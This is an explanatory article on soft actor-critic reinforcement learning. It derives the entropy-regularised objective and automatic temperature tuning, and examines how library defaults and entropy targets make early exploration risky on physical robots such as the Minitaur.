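# Entropy and exploration in soft actor-critic, and the cost of high initial entropy in safety-critical control

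## What does soft actor-critic maximise?

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, a procedure by which a controller learns from trial and error which actions lead to a high numerical score. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced it in January 2018. It suits tasks where the output is a set of real numbers rather than a choice from a fixed list of options, such as setting the joint angles of a robot, the steering angle of a car or the opening of a valve. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises only the score, while SAC maximises the score plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The bonus keeps the controller trying alternatives, which helps it find good behaviour. The drawback is that a new controller acts almost at random, which can do serious damage on a machine that can fall, crash or overheat.

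### A robot learning to walk

In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) used SAC to teach a Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with two motors per leg, to walk on a real floor. They used no simulator and no prior model of how the robot moves. The Minitaur weighs about 7 kg and has a body 60 cm long, according to *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020), a later study with the same kind of robot.

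The *state* is the information the controller uses to choose an action. For the Minitaur, it includes the motor angles, the body's roll and pitch, and how fast the roll and pitch are changing. It also includes the previous five readings and actions, because signals arrive late and the feet hit the ground abruptly. The *action* is a list of eight numbers, a swing angle and an extension for each leg, which a simpler, lower-level controller turns into motor positions. The *reward* is a single number given after each action. It rose with the Minitaur's forward speed, measured by motion capture, and fell when the robot moved jerkily, pitched steeply or extended its front legs under its body. The team added the last two penalties because those behaviours were the most common failures that required a person to reset the robot.

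The *return* is the sum of all future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a *discount* γ for every step into the future. The SAC papers set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its value. A *policy* gives, for each state, a probability distribution over actions. SAC stores the policy in one neural network, the *actor*, and trains a second kind of network, the *critic*, to estimate how good each action is in each state. It saves each of the robot's transitions (state, action, reward, next state) in a *replay buffer* that holds up to a million of them, and trains both networks on random samples from the buffer.

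SAC's replay buffer is useful on physical robots because it lets the algorithm learn from the same data many times. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual comparison algorithm, needs new data for nearly every round of learning and soon discards it. With SAC, the Minitaur robot learned to walk from 160,000 control steps, about two hours of real time.

### Entropy can be negative

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a finite list of actions it is

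$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log \pi(a\mid s),$$

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A robot that always makes the same choice between two actions has entropy 0, and one that tosses a fair coin has log 2, about 0.69 nats, which is the most that two options allow. The value never drops below zero, because no probability exceeds 1.

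The Minitaur's actions are continuous, so the sum in the entropy formula becomes an integral and the probabilities become densities. Densities can exceed 1, so entropy can be negative. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has density 1/w and entropy log w, which is 0.69 nats for the range from −1 to 1, zero for an interval of width 1, and −2.3 nats for an interval of width 0.1. Negative entropy means only that the policy's actions are concentrated in a small region. Entropy also depends on the units. Expressing an angle in degrees instead of radians adds about 4 nats without changing the robot's behaviour.

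For most purposes, only differences in continuous entropy matter. Its sign also matters when episodes can end early, because SAC adds the entropy bonus at every step until the episode ends. In a walking task where a fall ends the episode, positive entropy adds a little to the return for each step the agent stays upright. Negative entropy subtracts a little at each step, so if the reward for walking were weak enough, falling early would score higher.

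### The objective and the temperature

The maximum-entropy objective adds the entropy of the policy, at every state the robot visits, to the reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\big(r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}_t\big)\Big],$$

where r_t is the reward at step t and H_t is the policy's entropy in the state the robot visits at that step. This objective is slightly simpler than what SAC optimises, since SAC discounts future rewards but does not discount the states it trains on. The *temperature* α sets how much reward one nat of entropy is worth. When α is zero, the objective is the ordinary reinforcement learning objective. Only the ratio of reward to temperature affects the best policy, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten.

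Soft actor-critic is sensitive to the size of the reward relative to the entropy bonus. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) varied the reward scale on a simulated four-legged walker in *Soft Actor-Critic*, the paper that introduced the algorithm. When rewards were small relative to the bonus, the policy stayed close to uniform and failed to exploit the reward. When rewards were large, the policy learned fast at first, then became nearly deterministic and got stuck in mediocre behaviour. The researchers then tuned the scale by hand for each task, but their later work adjusts the temperature automatically to keep average entropy near a target.

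Because the sum runs over the whole future, the objective also favours *reaching* states where the policy can act randomly without losing much reward. Suppose two stances earn the Minitaur the same reward, but many leg movements keep it upright in the first and only one does in the second. SAC assigns the first stance a higher value. Boltzmann exploration, a simpler scheme, randomises the current choice without accounting for the policy's entropy in later states. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) stress this difference in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*.

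### Why the best policy is a Boltzmann distribution

The critic estimates the *soft Q-value* Q(s,a): the reward for taking action a in state s, plus the discounted rewards and entropy bonuses of all later steps. (The *plain Q-value* leaves out the bonuses.) The bonus for the current step is missing from it, because the action is already settled. It appears in the *soft value* of a state, which averages over an action still to come:

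$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

The two quantities are linked by the *soft Bellman backup*:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big],$$

where s′ is the next state. The backup doubles as a recipe for finding Q. Start with any guess, compute the right-hand side for every state and action, replace the guess with the result, and repeat. For a finite set of actions, Haarnoja and colleagues proved that this converges to the true soft Q-value of the policy.

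Now hold the Q-values fixed and ask which policy makes V(s) as large as possible. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, derives the answer for a finite list of actions. The probabilities have to sum to one, so the derivation attaches a Lagrange multiplier λ to that condition, differentiates with respect to the probability of one action, and sets the result to zero:

$$Q(s,a) - \alpha\big(1+\log\pi(a\mid s)\big) - \lambda = 0.$$

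Apart from Q and log π, every term here is the same for all actions. Hence log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a)/α plus a constant, and the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q(s,a')/\alpha\big)}.$$

Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution, with −Q in the role of energy, and the name "temperature" comes from there. Substituting it back into the soft value gives a neat result. The quantity Q − α log π* comes out the same for every action, so the average over actions is trivial:

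$$V^*(s) = \alpha\log\sum_a \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big).$$

For continuous actions the sum becomes an integral, α log ∫ exp(Q(s,a)/α) da, the form Haarnoja and colleagues proved in their 2017 paper. The algorithm is called "soft" because this expression is a softened maximum, which approaches the largest Q-value as α shrinks to zero.

To see what the temperature does, suppose the robot has started to tip and can take either a short step with a soft Q-value of 10 or a long step with a soft Q-value of 8.

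| Temperature α | Chance of short step | Chance of long step | Entropy (nats) | Average Q | Soft value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.09 | 9.96 | 10.01 |
| 2 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.58 | 9.46 | 10.63 |
| 10 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 0.69 | 9.10 | 15.98 |

At the highest temperature the state has a soft value of nearly 16 although neither action is worth more than 10. Almost 7 of those points are entropy bonus, and the policy gives up 0.9 points of average Q to collect them. (The table holds the Q-values fixed. In SAC they contain later bonuses, so they move with the temperature as well.)

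At any temperature above zero, the policy sometimes takes the worse action. At 0.5, the robot takes the long step 1.8 per cent of the time, which would be far too often if the long step meant a fall. Reducing that probability to one in a million requires a gap between the Q-values of about 13.8 times the temperature, which is about 7 points at a temperature of 0.5 and 138 points at a temperature of 10. How well a Boltzmann policy avoids a dangerous action therefore depends on the size of this gap relative to the temperature.

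### The squashed Gaussian

With eight continuous actions, nobody can compute the integral exactly or sample directly from the Boltzmann distribution. SAC instead fits a simpler distribution to it as closely as possible.

For each of the eight action numbers the actor outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The algorithm draws a Gaussian sample u = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, and passes it through the function tanh, which squeezes the whole number line into the interval from −1 to 1. A fixed rescaling then maps the result onto the range the motor allows. Squeezing changes the densities, so the log-probability needs a correction:

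$$\log\pi(a\mid s) = \log\mathcal{N}(u;\mu,\sigma) - \sum_i\log\big(1-\tanh^2(u_i)\big).$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists omitting this correction among the most common SAC bugs. The program may run without errors, but it computes the wrong entropy and so trains the actor on the wrong objective.

The bounds limit entropy to log 2 per action number, or about 5.5 nats for all eight, and only a uniform distribution would reach that maximum. Widening the Gaussian raises entropy up to a point and then lowers it, because tanh pushes more of the samples close to the limits. Bista's code caps σ at about 7.4. With a mean of zero and σ at that cap, about 84 per cent of samples land beyond ±0.9, so the robot mostly jerks its legs from one extreme to the other.

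The Gaussian is also limited by having only one peak. If swinging a leg either forward or back would save the robot, but holding it still would not, the Boltzmann policy splits its probability between the two good actions. Apart from the pile-up at the limits, the actor has to concentrate its probability on one side or spread it across the bad actions in between.

### One full training step

The robot reads its state, draws an action from the actor's distribution and executes it. The computer adds the transition to the replay buffer, along with a flag d that equals 1 if the episode ended there, for instance in a fall, and 0 otherwise. It then samples 256 stored transitions at random. For each of them it draws a fresh action a′ from the *current* actor at the next state s′, and computes a target for the critics:

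$$y = r + \gamma(1-d)\Big(\min_{i=1,2}\bar{Q}_i(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\Big).$$

This is the soft Bellman backup with one sample in place of the averages. If the reward is 1, the two critics give 20 and 22, the log-density of a′ is −3 and the temperature is 0.2, the target is 1 + 0.99 × (20 + 0.6), or about 21.4. If the robot had fallen, the target would be the reward alone, 1. Unless the designer adds a penalty, a fall lowers the critics' estimates only through the future reward and entropy the robot loses.

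Each critic takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its estimate Q(s,a) and the target. The critics can learn from old data because the backup uses what followed action a in state s, regardless of which policy chose a, and samples the next action a′ from the current policy.

Soft actor-critic uses two critics because the actor's training favours actions with high estimates, and an estimate can be high by mistake. With one critic, such mistakes would feed into the next round of targets and grow. Two critics that start from different random weights are less likely to overrate the same action, so the lower of their estimates is safer to use. Haarnoja and colleagues found that a single critic could still learn to control a simulated humanoid whose actions have 21 dimensions, but two learned markedly faster. The bars over the Q's in the target denote slow copies of the critics,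 which move 0.5 per cent of the way towards the current weights at each update. Without these copies, the target would shift whenever the critics did.

Next comes the actor, which takes a gradient step on the loss

$$J_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi}\Big[\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) - \min_{i=1,2}Q_i(s,a)\Big].$$

The Q-term pulls the distribution towards actions with high estimated values, and the log-probability term penalises concentration. Up to a constant, the loss equals α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch, between the actor's distribution and the Boltzmann policy. An actor that could represent any distribution would converge to the Boltzmann policy, but in practice it settles on the closest squashed Gaussian it can find. Because the action is a smooth function of μ, σ and the noise ε, the algorithm can backpropagate the critic's gradient through the action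 to the actor's weights. It then updates the temperature and the slow critic copies to complete the step.

Haarnoja and colleagues proved that alternating exact versions of these critic and actor updates never lowers the soft Q-value for any state and action, and converges to the best policy in the chosen family of distributions. The proof assumes a finite set of actions and values stored in a table. There is no such guarantee for neural networks and sampled gradients, so the evidence for SAC is experimental.

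### Why reward entropy at all?

The idea is about ten years older than SAC. Brian Ziebart and colleagues used it in 2008 for inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward from observed behaviour, and Ziebart worked out much of the theory in his 2010 thesis at Carnegie Mellon University. Emanuel Todorov, Marc Toussaint and others arrived at similar objectives by treating control as probabilistic inference. Most of these methods relied on tables of values or very simple distributions.

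Soft Q-learning (Haarnoja and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to neural networks and continuous actions. It learned the optimal soft Q-value directly and trained a separate network to draw approximate samples from the Boltzmann policy, so its results depended on the quality of that sampler. SAC, introduced in January 2018, instead evaluates the actor's current policy and then improves it. The first version used an extra network for the soft value. The December 2018 version dropped that network as unnecessary, automated the temperature and moved from simulation to real machines. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues, 2018), a companion paper from the same month, describes the Minitaur system in more detail.

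Existing methods explored by adding noise to a deterministic policy or by starting from a very random one. The 2017 paper argued for using the entropy bonus to make randomness part of the objective. Its reasoning was that a policy that has learned all the ways to move forward is less likely to get trapped in a poor one, and is a good starting point for learning a particular gait later. The first SAC paper added that the policy explores widely while still abandoning clearly bad options, and that it splits its probability evenly between equally good ones. It also said that training is faster and varies less from run to run. Another claimed benefit is that such policies cope better with disturbances.

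Haarnoja and colleagues trained SAC five times on the hardest simulated humanoid task and compared it with five runs of a deterministic variant, whose results varied far more from run to run. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the entropy bonus, because the variant also lacked the extra value network and used noise of a fixed size. On the other benchmark tasks, the variant performed about as well as SAC.

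Safety enters the 2018 argument only as a reason to learn from few samples, because an untrained policy can lose its balance and too many falls will eventually damage the robot. Sample efficiency has since improved. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) taught a four-legged robot to walk on grass, mulch and a hiking trail in about 20 minutes. Shorter training leaves less time for accidents, although the total also depends on how often the robot falls per minute.

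### Safe while learning, and safe once finished

A *failure state* is a state the system must never enter, such as a fall for the Minitaur or a collision for a car. A *cost* is a signal, separate from reward, that counts unsafe events, for example 1 whenever the robot's body hits the floor and 0 otherwise. It is kept separate because anything inside the reward can be traded against anything else in it. If a fall loses ten points but a reckless gait earns twelve more than a careful one before that penalty, the reckless gait still gets more total reward. With a limit on cost, extra reward can't make up for exceeding the limit.

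SAC maximises reward and entropy, and its objective has no separate term for safety violations. The 2018 Minitaur team discouraged the most common failures through the reward. *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* also uses SAC, but makes safety a constraint, separate from the constraint on the policy's entropy. Bista warns that plain SAC does not guarantee that a system will avoid collisions or stay within any other safety limit, and that its random actions can take the system into unsafe regions.

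Safety *during training* concerns failures between the first random action and the last update, while safety of the *deployed policy* concerns how often the finished controller fails once learning has stopped. The two can differ, partly because the robot acts differently in each phase. While learning, it samples actions from the actor's distribution. For evaluation, Haarnoja and colleagues used the mean action instead, which generally earned a higher return. This makes the robot's choice of action deterministic, but the mean still comes from training on soft Q-values, and they note that it is not in general the action with the highest expected return.

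Standard learning curves show little about safety during training. The SAC papers ran one evaluation episode with the mean action every 1,000 steps and plotted its return, so a training run with thousands of falls can produce the same curve as one with a handful. The Minitaur trained for 160,000 steps over roughly 400 episodes, an average of 400 steps per episode. The maximum was 500, so a fair number of episodes must have ended early. Haarnoja and colleagues do not report how many of those ended in a fall and how many ended because the robot had wandered too far from its starting point. The difference hardly matters in a simulator, but falls wear down a real robot and eventually make repairs necessary.

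## How random is an untrained agent, and how does its randomness fall?

Four settings determine how randomly a SAC agent acts early in training. During *warm-up steps*, at the start of training, the program draws each action uniformly from the allowed range instead of using the actor. The *initial standard deviation* σ₀ is the spread of the actor's Gaussian before any training. The *initial temperature* is the weight on the entropy bonus at the first update. The *target entropy* is the average entropy that automatic temperature tuning steers the policy toward, and it matters mostly later in training. Changing one setting can have no effect while another overrides it.

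### Library defaults

Anyone who runs SAC from a software library inherits its default values for these settings, and the defaults differ between libraries. *Source code for stable_baselines3.sac.sac*, from the widely used Stable-Baselines3 library, sets the warm-up to 100 steps. The documentation for Spinning Up, OpenAI's teaching library, gives a default of 10,000 steps, and *Source code for spinup.algos.pytorch.sac.sac* describes the warm-up as an aid to exploration. *Soft Actor-Critic (SAC)*, from the documentation of the skrl library, sets the warm-up to zero. The Minitaur took about 22 steps a second, so 100 warm-up steps would last under five seconds on that robot and 10,000 would last about seven and a half minutes.

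With a warm-up of zero, the first action comes from the untrained actor, which can still be highly random. According to Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.sac.policies*, the logarithm of σ is the direct output of a linear layer. An untrained layer gives values near zero, so σ₀ is close to 1. The code also has a `log_std_init` parameter, but it applies only when the user switches on a different kind of exploration noise, so its default of −3 doesn't lower σ₀ to 0.05 in ordinary SAC.

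The CleanRL library squeezes the same output into the range from −5 to 2, according to its documentation page *Soft Actor-Critic (SAC)*. An output of zero becomes −1.5, the middle of that range, so σ₀ is about 0.22. This makes the first actions far less random, though the documentation gives numerical stability as the reason and does not mention safety.

| Default | Stable-Baselines3 | CleanRL |
|---|---|---|
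| Initial standard deviation σ₀ | about 1 | about 0.22 |
| Initial temperature | 1 | 1 |
| Learning rate for the temperature | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
| Target entropy | −1 per action number | −1 per action number |

Both libraries tune the temperature automatically by default. Spinning Up keeps it fixed at 0.2.

### From 0.67 nats to −1

For an action between −1 and 1, the uniform maximum is 0.69 nats. The entropy of a squashed Gaussian is the entropy of the Gaussian plus the average of the tanh correction:

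$$\mathcal{H} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e) + \log\sigma + \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1-\tanh^2 u)\big].$$

With a mean of zero and σ = 1, the first term is 1.42, the second is zero and the third is −0.75, so the total is 0.67 nats. An untrained Stable-Baselines3 actor's entropy is therefore about 0.02 nats below that of a uniform distribution. *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) plots the distributions for simulated legged robots and describes exploration with σ₀ = 1 as near-uniform. With σ₀ = 0.15, the actions cluster around the robot's default joint positions.

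The usual target is −1 nat per action number. Setting the formula equal to −1 and solving for σ gives about 0.09, provided the mean is near the middle of the range. (Near a limit, tanh compresses the samples, so the same entropy goes with a wider Gaussian.)

| Distribution of the action | Entropy (nats) | Chance of an action beyond ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.69 | 50% |
| σ = 1 | 0.67 | 58% |
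| σ = 0.22 | −0.13 | 1.4% |
| σ = 0.15 | −0.50 | 0.025% |
| σ = 0.09 | −1.00 | about one in a billion |

The actor with σ = 1 makes large movements slightly more often than a uniform draw does, because tanh pushes samples outwards. The last column also shows that the entropy figure is a poor guide to the tails. A seemingly modest fall from −0.13 to −1 nat turns large movements from a regular event into one that practically never happens.

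When the numbers that make up an action are independent, their entropies add up. For a robot whose actions have eight numbers, like the Minitaur, entropy starts at about 5.4 nats and the target is −8 nats. The exponential of entropy measures the effective volume of a distribution, so this drop of 13.4 nats shrinks the region the robot samples from by a factor of about 600,000.

The entropy target of −1 per action number is a rule of thumb. Haarnoja and colleagues list it among their settings, for example −6 for a simulated two-legged runner with six action numbers, but do not derive it. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it remains the usual choice, but safety-critical control may need a more conservative target.

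### Deriving automatic temperature tuning

A good fixed temperature is hard to choose, because the right figure drifts even within a single run as the policy improves and rewards grow. Haarnoja and colleagues turned the problem round. The designer chooses a minimum entropy and the algorithm finds the temperature that produces it:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big] \ge \bar{\mathcal{H}} \;\text{ for every } t.$$

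The left side of the constraint is the policy's entropy averaged over the states it visits at step t, and H̄ is the target entropy. The objective now contains only the reward.

Consider the last step of an episode, where there is no future to worry about. The standard method is to attach a multiplier α ≥ 0 to the constraint and add it to the objective:

$$L(\pi,\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big] - \bar{\mathcal{H}}\Big).$$

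Suppose an opponent picks α to make L as small as possible. If the policy's entropy is below the target, the bracket is negative and the opponent can lower L without limit by raising α. If the entropy is above the target, the opponent's best choice is α = 0, which reduces L to the reward. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest reward among those that meet the constraint.

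The expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities and entropy is concave, so the order of the two optimisations can be swapped as long as some policy exceeds the target. (This property is called strong duality.) The problem becomes

$$\min_{\alpha\ge 0}\;\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)\big] - \alpha\bar{\mathcal{H}}.$$

The inner maximisation is the maximum-entropy objective from the previous section, with the multiplier α as its temperature. At the solution, raising the minimum entropy by a small amount lowers the reward by α times that amount.

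For earlier steps the argument runs backwards in time. The soft Q-value takes the place of the reward, and each step gets its own temperature. SAC then drops the time index and keeps a single α, which it trains on the loss

$$J(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi}\big[-\alpha\,\big(\log\pi(a\mid s) + \bar{\mathcal{H}}\big)\big].$$

The slope of this loss with respect to α is the policy's average entropy minus the target. If the policy is more random than the target, gradient descent lowers the temperature, which shrinks the bonus for randomness; if it is less random, the temperature rises. An untrained actor has an entropy of 0.67 nats per action dimension, well above a target of −1, so its temperature starts to fall at the first update.

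In theory, α should change only after the policy is optimal for the current α. SAC instead takes one gradient step on the policy and one on α. Such shortcuts converge when the problem is convex, but training a neural network is not a convex problem. Haarnoja and colleagues justify their shortcut on the grounds that it works in practice.

### How long the temperature takes to fall

Stable-Baselines3 trains log α in place of α, which keeps the temperature positive. It uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. As long as the gradient keeps the same sign and roughly the same size, every update moves log α by about the learning rate, no matter how far the entropy is from the target. Going from a temperature of 1 to 0.01 means lowering log α by 4.6, and at 0.0003 per update that takes

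$$\frac{\log 1 - \log 0.01}{0.0003} = \frac{4.605}{0.0003} \approx 15{,}000 \text{ updates}.$$

With CleanRL's learning rate of 0.001, the temperature α takes about 4,600 updates to fall from 1 to 0.01. If Adam changed α by 0.0003 per update, instead of changing log α, the same fall would take only 3,300 updates, but α would be nearly zero after 33 more and negative after the next.

Stable-Baselines3 makes one update per control step by default. At the Minitaur's control rate, 15,000 updates would then take about 11 minutes, or nearly 40 episodes of average length, which is a tenth of the Minitaur's training run.

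Whether this delay matters depends on the size of the rewards. Suppose the soft Q-value falls off quadratically around the best action a\*:

$$Q(s,a) \approx Q_{\max} - \tfrac{1}{2}k\,(a-a^*)^2.$$

The Boltzmann policy is then a Gaussian with variance α/k, as long as it is narrow enough to fit within the limits. Reaching the target's standard deviation of 0.09 requires a temperature of 0.0081k.

In a task where k = 1, missing the best action by 0.1 loses 0.005 points. The temperature has to fall to 0.008, which takes 16,000 updates. Until then, even accurate Q-values have little influence on the policy. At temperature 1, with perfect Q-values and the best action in the middle of the range, the policy chooses that action only 1.65 times as often as one at the limit. If all the rewards are multiplied by 100, the required temperature is 0.81, and Adam reaches it in about 700 updates. Automatic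 tuning makes the final policy largely independent of the reward's scale, but the default *starting* temperature is 1 whatever the scale. Stable-Baselines3 lets users choose another starting value, and starting at 0.1 saves about 7,700 updates in the unscaled task.

A high initial temperature may cancel the effect of a small σ₀. At first the critics' estimates barely differ between actions, so the entropy term dominates the actor's loss and the first updates widen the distribution. Sabatini and colleagues, who started with a small σ₀ to speed up learning, also set the initial temperature to 0.001. A long uniform warm-up cancels the effect of a small σ₀ more directly, because the program doesn't use the actor to choose actions until the warm-up ends.

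Lowering the target entropy hardly changes the early phase. An actor at 0.67 nats is above a target of either −1 or −2, and Adam takes steps of about the same size for both. The two runs start to differ only when the entropy approaches −1. Choosing a more conservative target, as the textbook advises, therefore makes the later policy more precise (a σ of about 0.03 for a target of −2) but prevents few of the machine's first falls. Changing the target over time also prevents few of them if the target never rises above the actor's current entropy.

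A falling temperature α reduces the reward for randomness but doesn't by itself concentrate the policy. If the critics give all actions about the same value, the actor's updates favour none of them, and entropy can stay high while α goes to zero. *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2021) documents a case of this in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions. The target entropy was 0.022 nats, 1 per cent of the maximum. The policy's entropy never got that low, and the temperature dropped exponentially, as one would expect if log α fell by a constant amount per update.

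### A minimum average, with no maximum

The constraint sets a minimum for entropy but no maximum. Haarnoja and colleagues thought a maximum was unnecessary because, when the agent observes the full state, some deterministic policy earns the highest return. They therefore expected that maximizing return would lower entropy to the minimum.

By the end of training, the policy's entropy is usually close to the target. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint*, Kobayashi (2023) trained SAC on three simulated walking and running tasks, each in two physics simulators, with 24 random seeds per task. The average entropy stayed close to the target in all of them. Kobayashi objects that SAC has therefore stopped maximising entropy and only holds it at a set value. That description is accurate, but the constrained problem only requires entropy to meet a minimum.

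Early in training, however, the critics have learned too little to push entropy down. A nearly uniform policy satisfies the entropy constraint with 1.67 nats per action dimension to spare. The loss therefore lowers the temperature at its usual pace, whether the agent is falling over every few seconds or harmlessly waving a leg.

The minimum also applies to entropy averaged over states. Haarnoja and colleagues chose this so that the policy could explore where the best action is uncertain and be precise where good and bad actions clearly differ. Suppose a robot is tipping over in one state out of ten and steady in the rest. It can act uniformly at random whenever it tips and still average −1 nat per action number if its entropy in the steady states is −1.19. This requires narrowing σ from 0.09 to 0.074 in those states, a change too small to notice by watching the robot.

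In the quadratic example, σ is √(α/k) and all states share the same α, so the policy is precise in a dangerous state only if the critics have learned that k is large there. They may well have learned this for states the robot has visited often, but they have few examples from rare ones. If their estimates are flat in a rare dangerous state, the policy will be close to uniform where a mistake does the most harm. Learning that k is large requires experience of what happens after bad actions, and on a real machine that experience consists of accidents or near misses.

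The average also depends on which states go into it. Stable-Baselines3 computes it over transitions sampled from the replay buffer, so a walking robot's temperature still depends partly on states from early training, when it mostly fell. The target doesn't constrain entropy in states missing from the buffer. Kobayashi tested trained policies on a robot arm with six action dimensions, where standard SAC had a target entropy of −6. Entropy averaged −5.6 on new trajectories similar to those used in training. It dropped to −7.3 when the arm carried an unfamiliar half-kilogram weight, and to −7.4 when a person moved the arm by hand. The policy became less random in unfamiliar conditions, so low entropy in a given state is poor evidence that the policy has learned how to act there.

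### The same target on a different range

All the figures so far assume actions between −1 and 1. Let the real action be c times a normalised one, so that it runs from −c to c. Like the switch from radians to degrees, this adds a constant to the entropy, log c for each action number. With d action numbers,

$$\mathcal{H}(a) = \mathcal{H}(\tilde a) + \sum_{j=1}^{d}\log c_j,$$

where ã is the normalised action. The minus-dimension rule counts the action numbers and ignores their ranges, so a target of −1 per number can require very different behaviour:

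| Action range | Highest possible entropy (nats) | σ before squashing that meets a target of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | −1.61 | none |
| −0.25 to 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.42 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| −4 to 4 | 2.08 | 0.022 |

The top row is the worst case. On any range narrower than about 0.37, even a uniform policy has less entropy than the target of −1 nat, so the temperature rises at every update. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) demonstrated this on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks. When the range put the target out of reach, the temperature became very high and learning failed. A poor choice of units could therefore train a machine to act as randomly as its motors allow.

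Mohammadpour and colleagues propose setting the target entropy at a fixed fraction of the way from that of a practically deterministic policy, uniform over a width of 0.001, to that of a policy uniform over the whole action range. Their recommended fraction of 0.77 gives about −1.06 nats on the range from −1 to 1, close to the usual rule. The target moves with the range, so it remains achievable on the narrow ranges where the usual rule fails. It still depends partly on the choice of units, because the width of 0.001 stays the same when the units change. Multiplying the range by c shifts the target by 0.77 log c, whereas full independence from units would require a shift of log c.

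Stable-Baselines3 avoids the problem by computing entropy on the normalised action. CleanRL includes the action's scale in the log-probability, so its entropy target is in the environment's units. For a motor command between −0.25 and 0.25, the same default target therefore corresponds to a σ of 0.09 in Stable-Baselines3 and 0.42 in CleanRL. At 0.42, about one action in five is more than halfway from zero to either limit. CleanRL's untrained actor starts with an entropy of −1.5 nats on this motor, which is below the target, so the temperature initially rises from 1.

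Normalising doesn't help if the declared range is wrong. Sabatini and colleagues found that some environments in Isaac Lab, a robot simulator that runs thousands of copies in parallel, declare action limits far beyond anything a trained policy uses. SAC stretches its squashed Gaussian over the whole declared range, and the robots move erratically from the first iteration. If the declared range is ten times as wide as the useful one, a uniform draw for each joint has a one-in-ten chance of landing in the useful part. The four-legged robots in that study have 12 joints, so all 12 draws would land there in about one step in a trillion.

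## What does random action cost while a controller is learning?

A nearly uniform policy does little harm to some machines but wrecks others, depending largely on how quickly a bad action leads to failure and whether a later action can still undo it. Opening and closing a building's heating valve at random for a minute barely changes the room temperature, but moving a legged robot's joints at random for a minute will probably make it fall.

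### What makes a machine unforgiving

A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall 20 metres away can no longer stop in time. The controller's fatal mistake came earlier, when it didn't brake at the last moment that braking would still have worked. An action is *viable* if the machine can still avoid failure indefinitely afterwards. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, point out that a controller starting from a recoverable state stays safe exactly when every action it takes is viable. A uniform policy picks an unviable action with a probability equal to the unviable share of the action range, so it is most dangerous in states where only a narrow band of actions is viable.

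Even a small share adds up over an episode. If every step carries the same independent chance p of failure, the chance of at least one failure in n steps is

$$1-(1-p)^n, \qquad\text{for example}\qquad 1-0.99^{500}\approx 0.993.$$

A 1 per cent chance per step thus becomes a 99.3 per cent chance over 500 steps, the maximum length of a Minitaur episode. For 99 per cent of such episodes to finish without a failure, the chance per step has to be about 1 in 50,000. (Real steps are not independent, since a robot that is already tilting is more likely to fall than one standing squarely.)

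Frequent failure also limits what the agent can learn. With a 1 per cent chance of failure at each step, only about three episodes in 400 reach step 500, so the replay buffer contains very little about the later part of the task. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons why failures make it hard to learn on physical systems: they risk damage, resets take time, and a failure often provides little gradient information about what to do instead.

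The number of actuators matters because all of them must stay within safe limits at the same time. Suppose a robot has eight joints, and each must stay within the middle half of its range. The table applies to a squashed Gaussian centred on the middle of the range.

| Action distribution | One joint complies | All eight comply | All eight comply for 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 0.39% | practically never |
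| σ = 1 | 42% | 0.09% | practically never |
| σ = 0.22 | 98.6% | 89% | practically never |
| σ = 0.15 | 99.975% | 99.8% | 37% |
| σ = 0.09 | almost always | almost always | over 99.999% |

With σ = 1, the default in Stable-Baselines3, the robot complies on about one step in 1,100. With 12 joints, it would comply on about one in 36,000. With σ = 0.15, a violation is unlikely on any single step, but nearly two out of three episodes still contain one.

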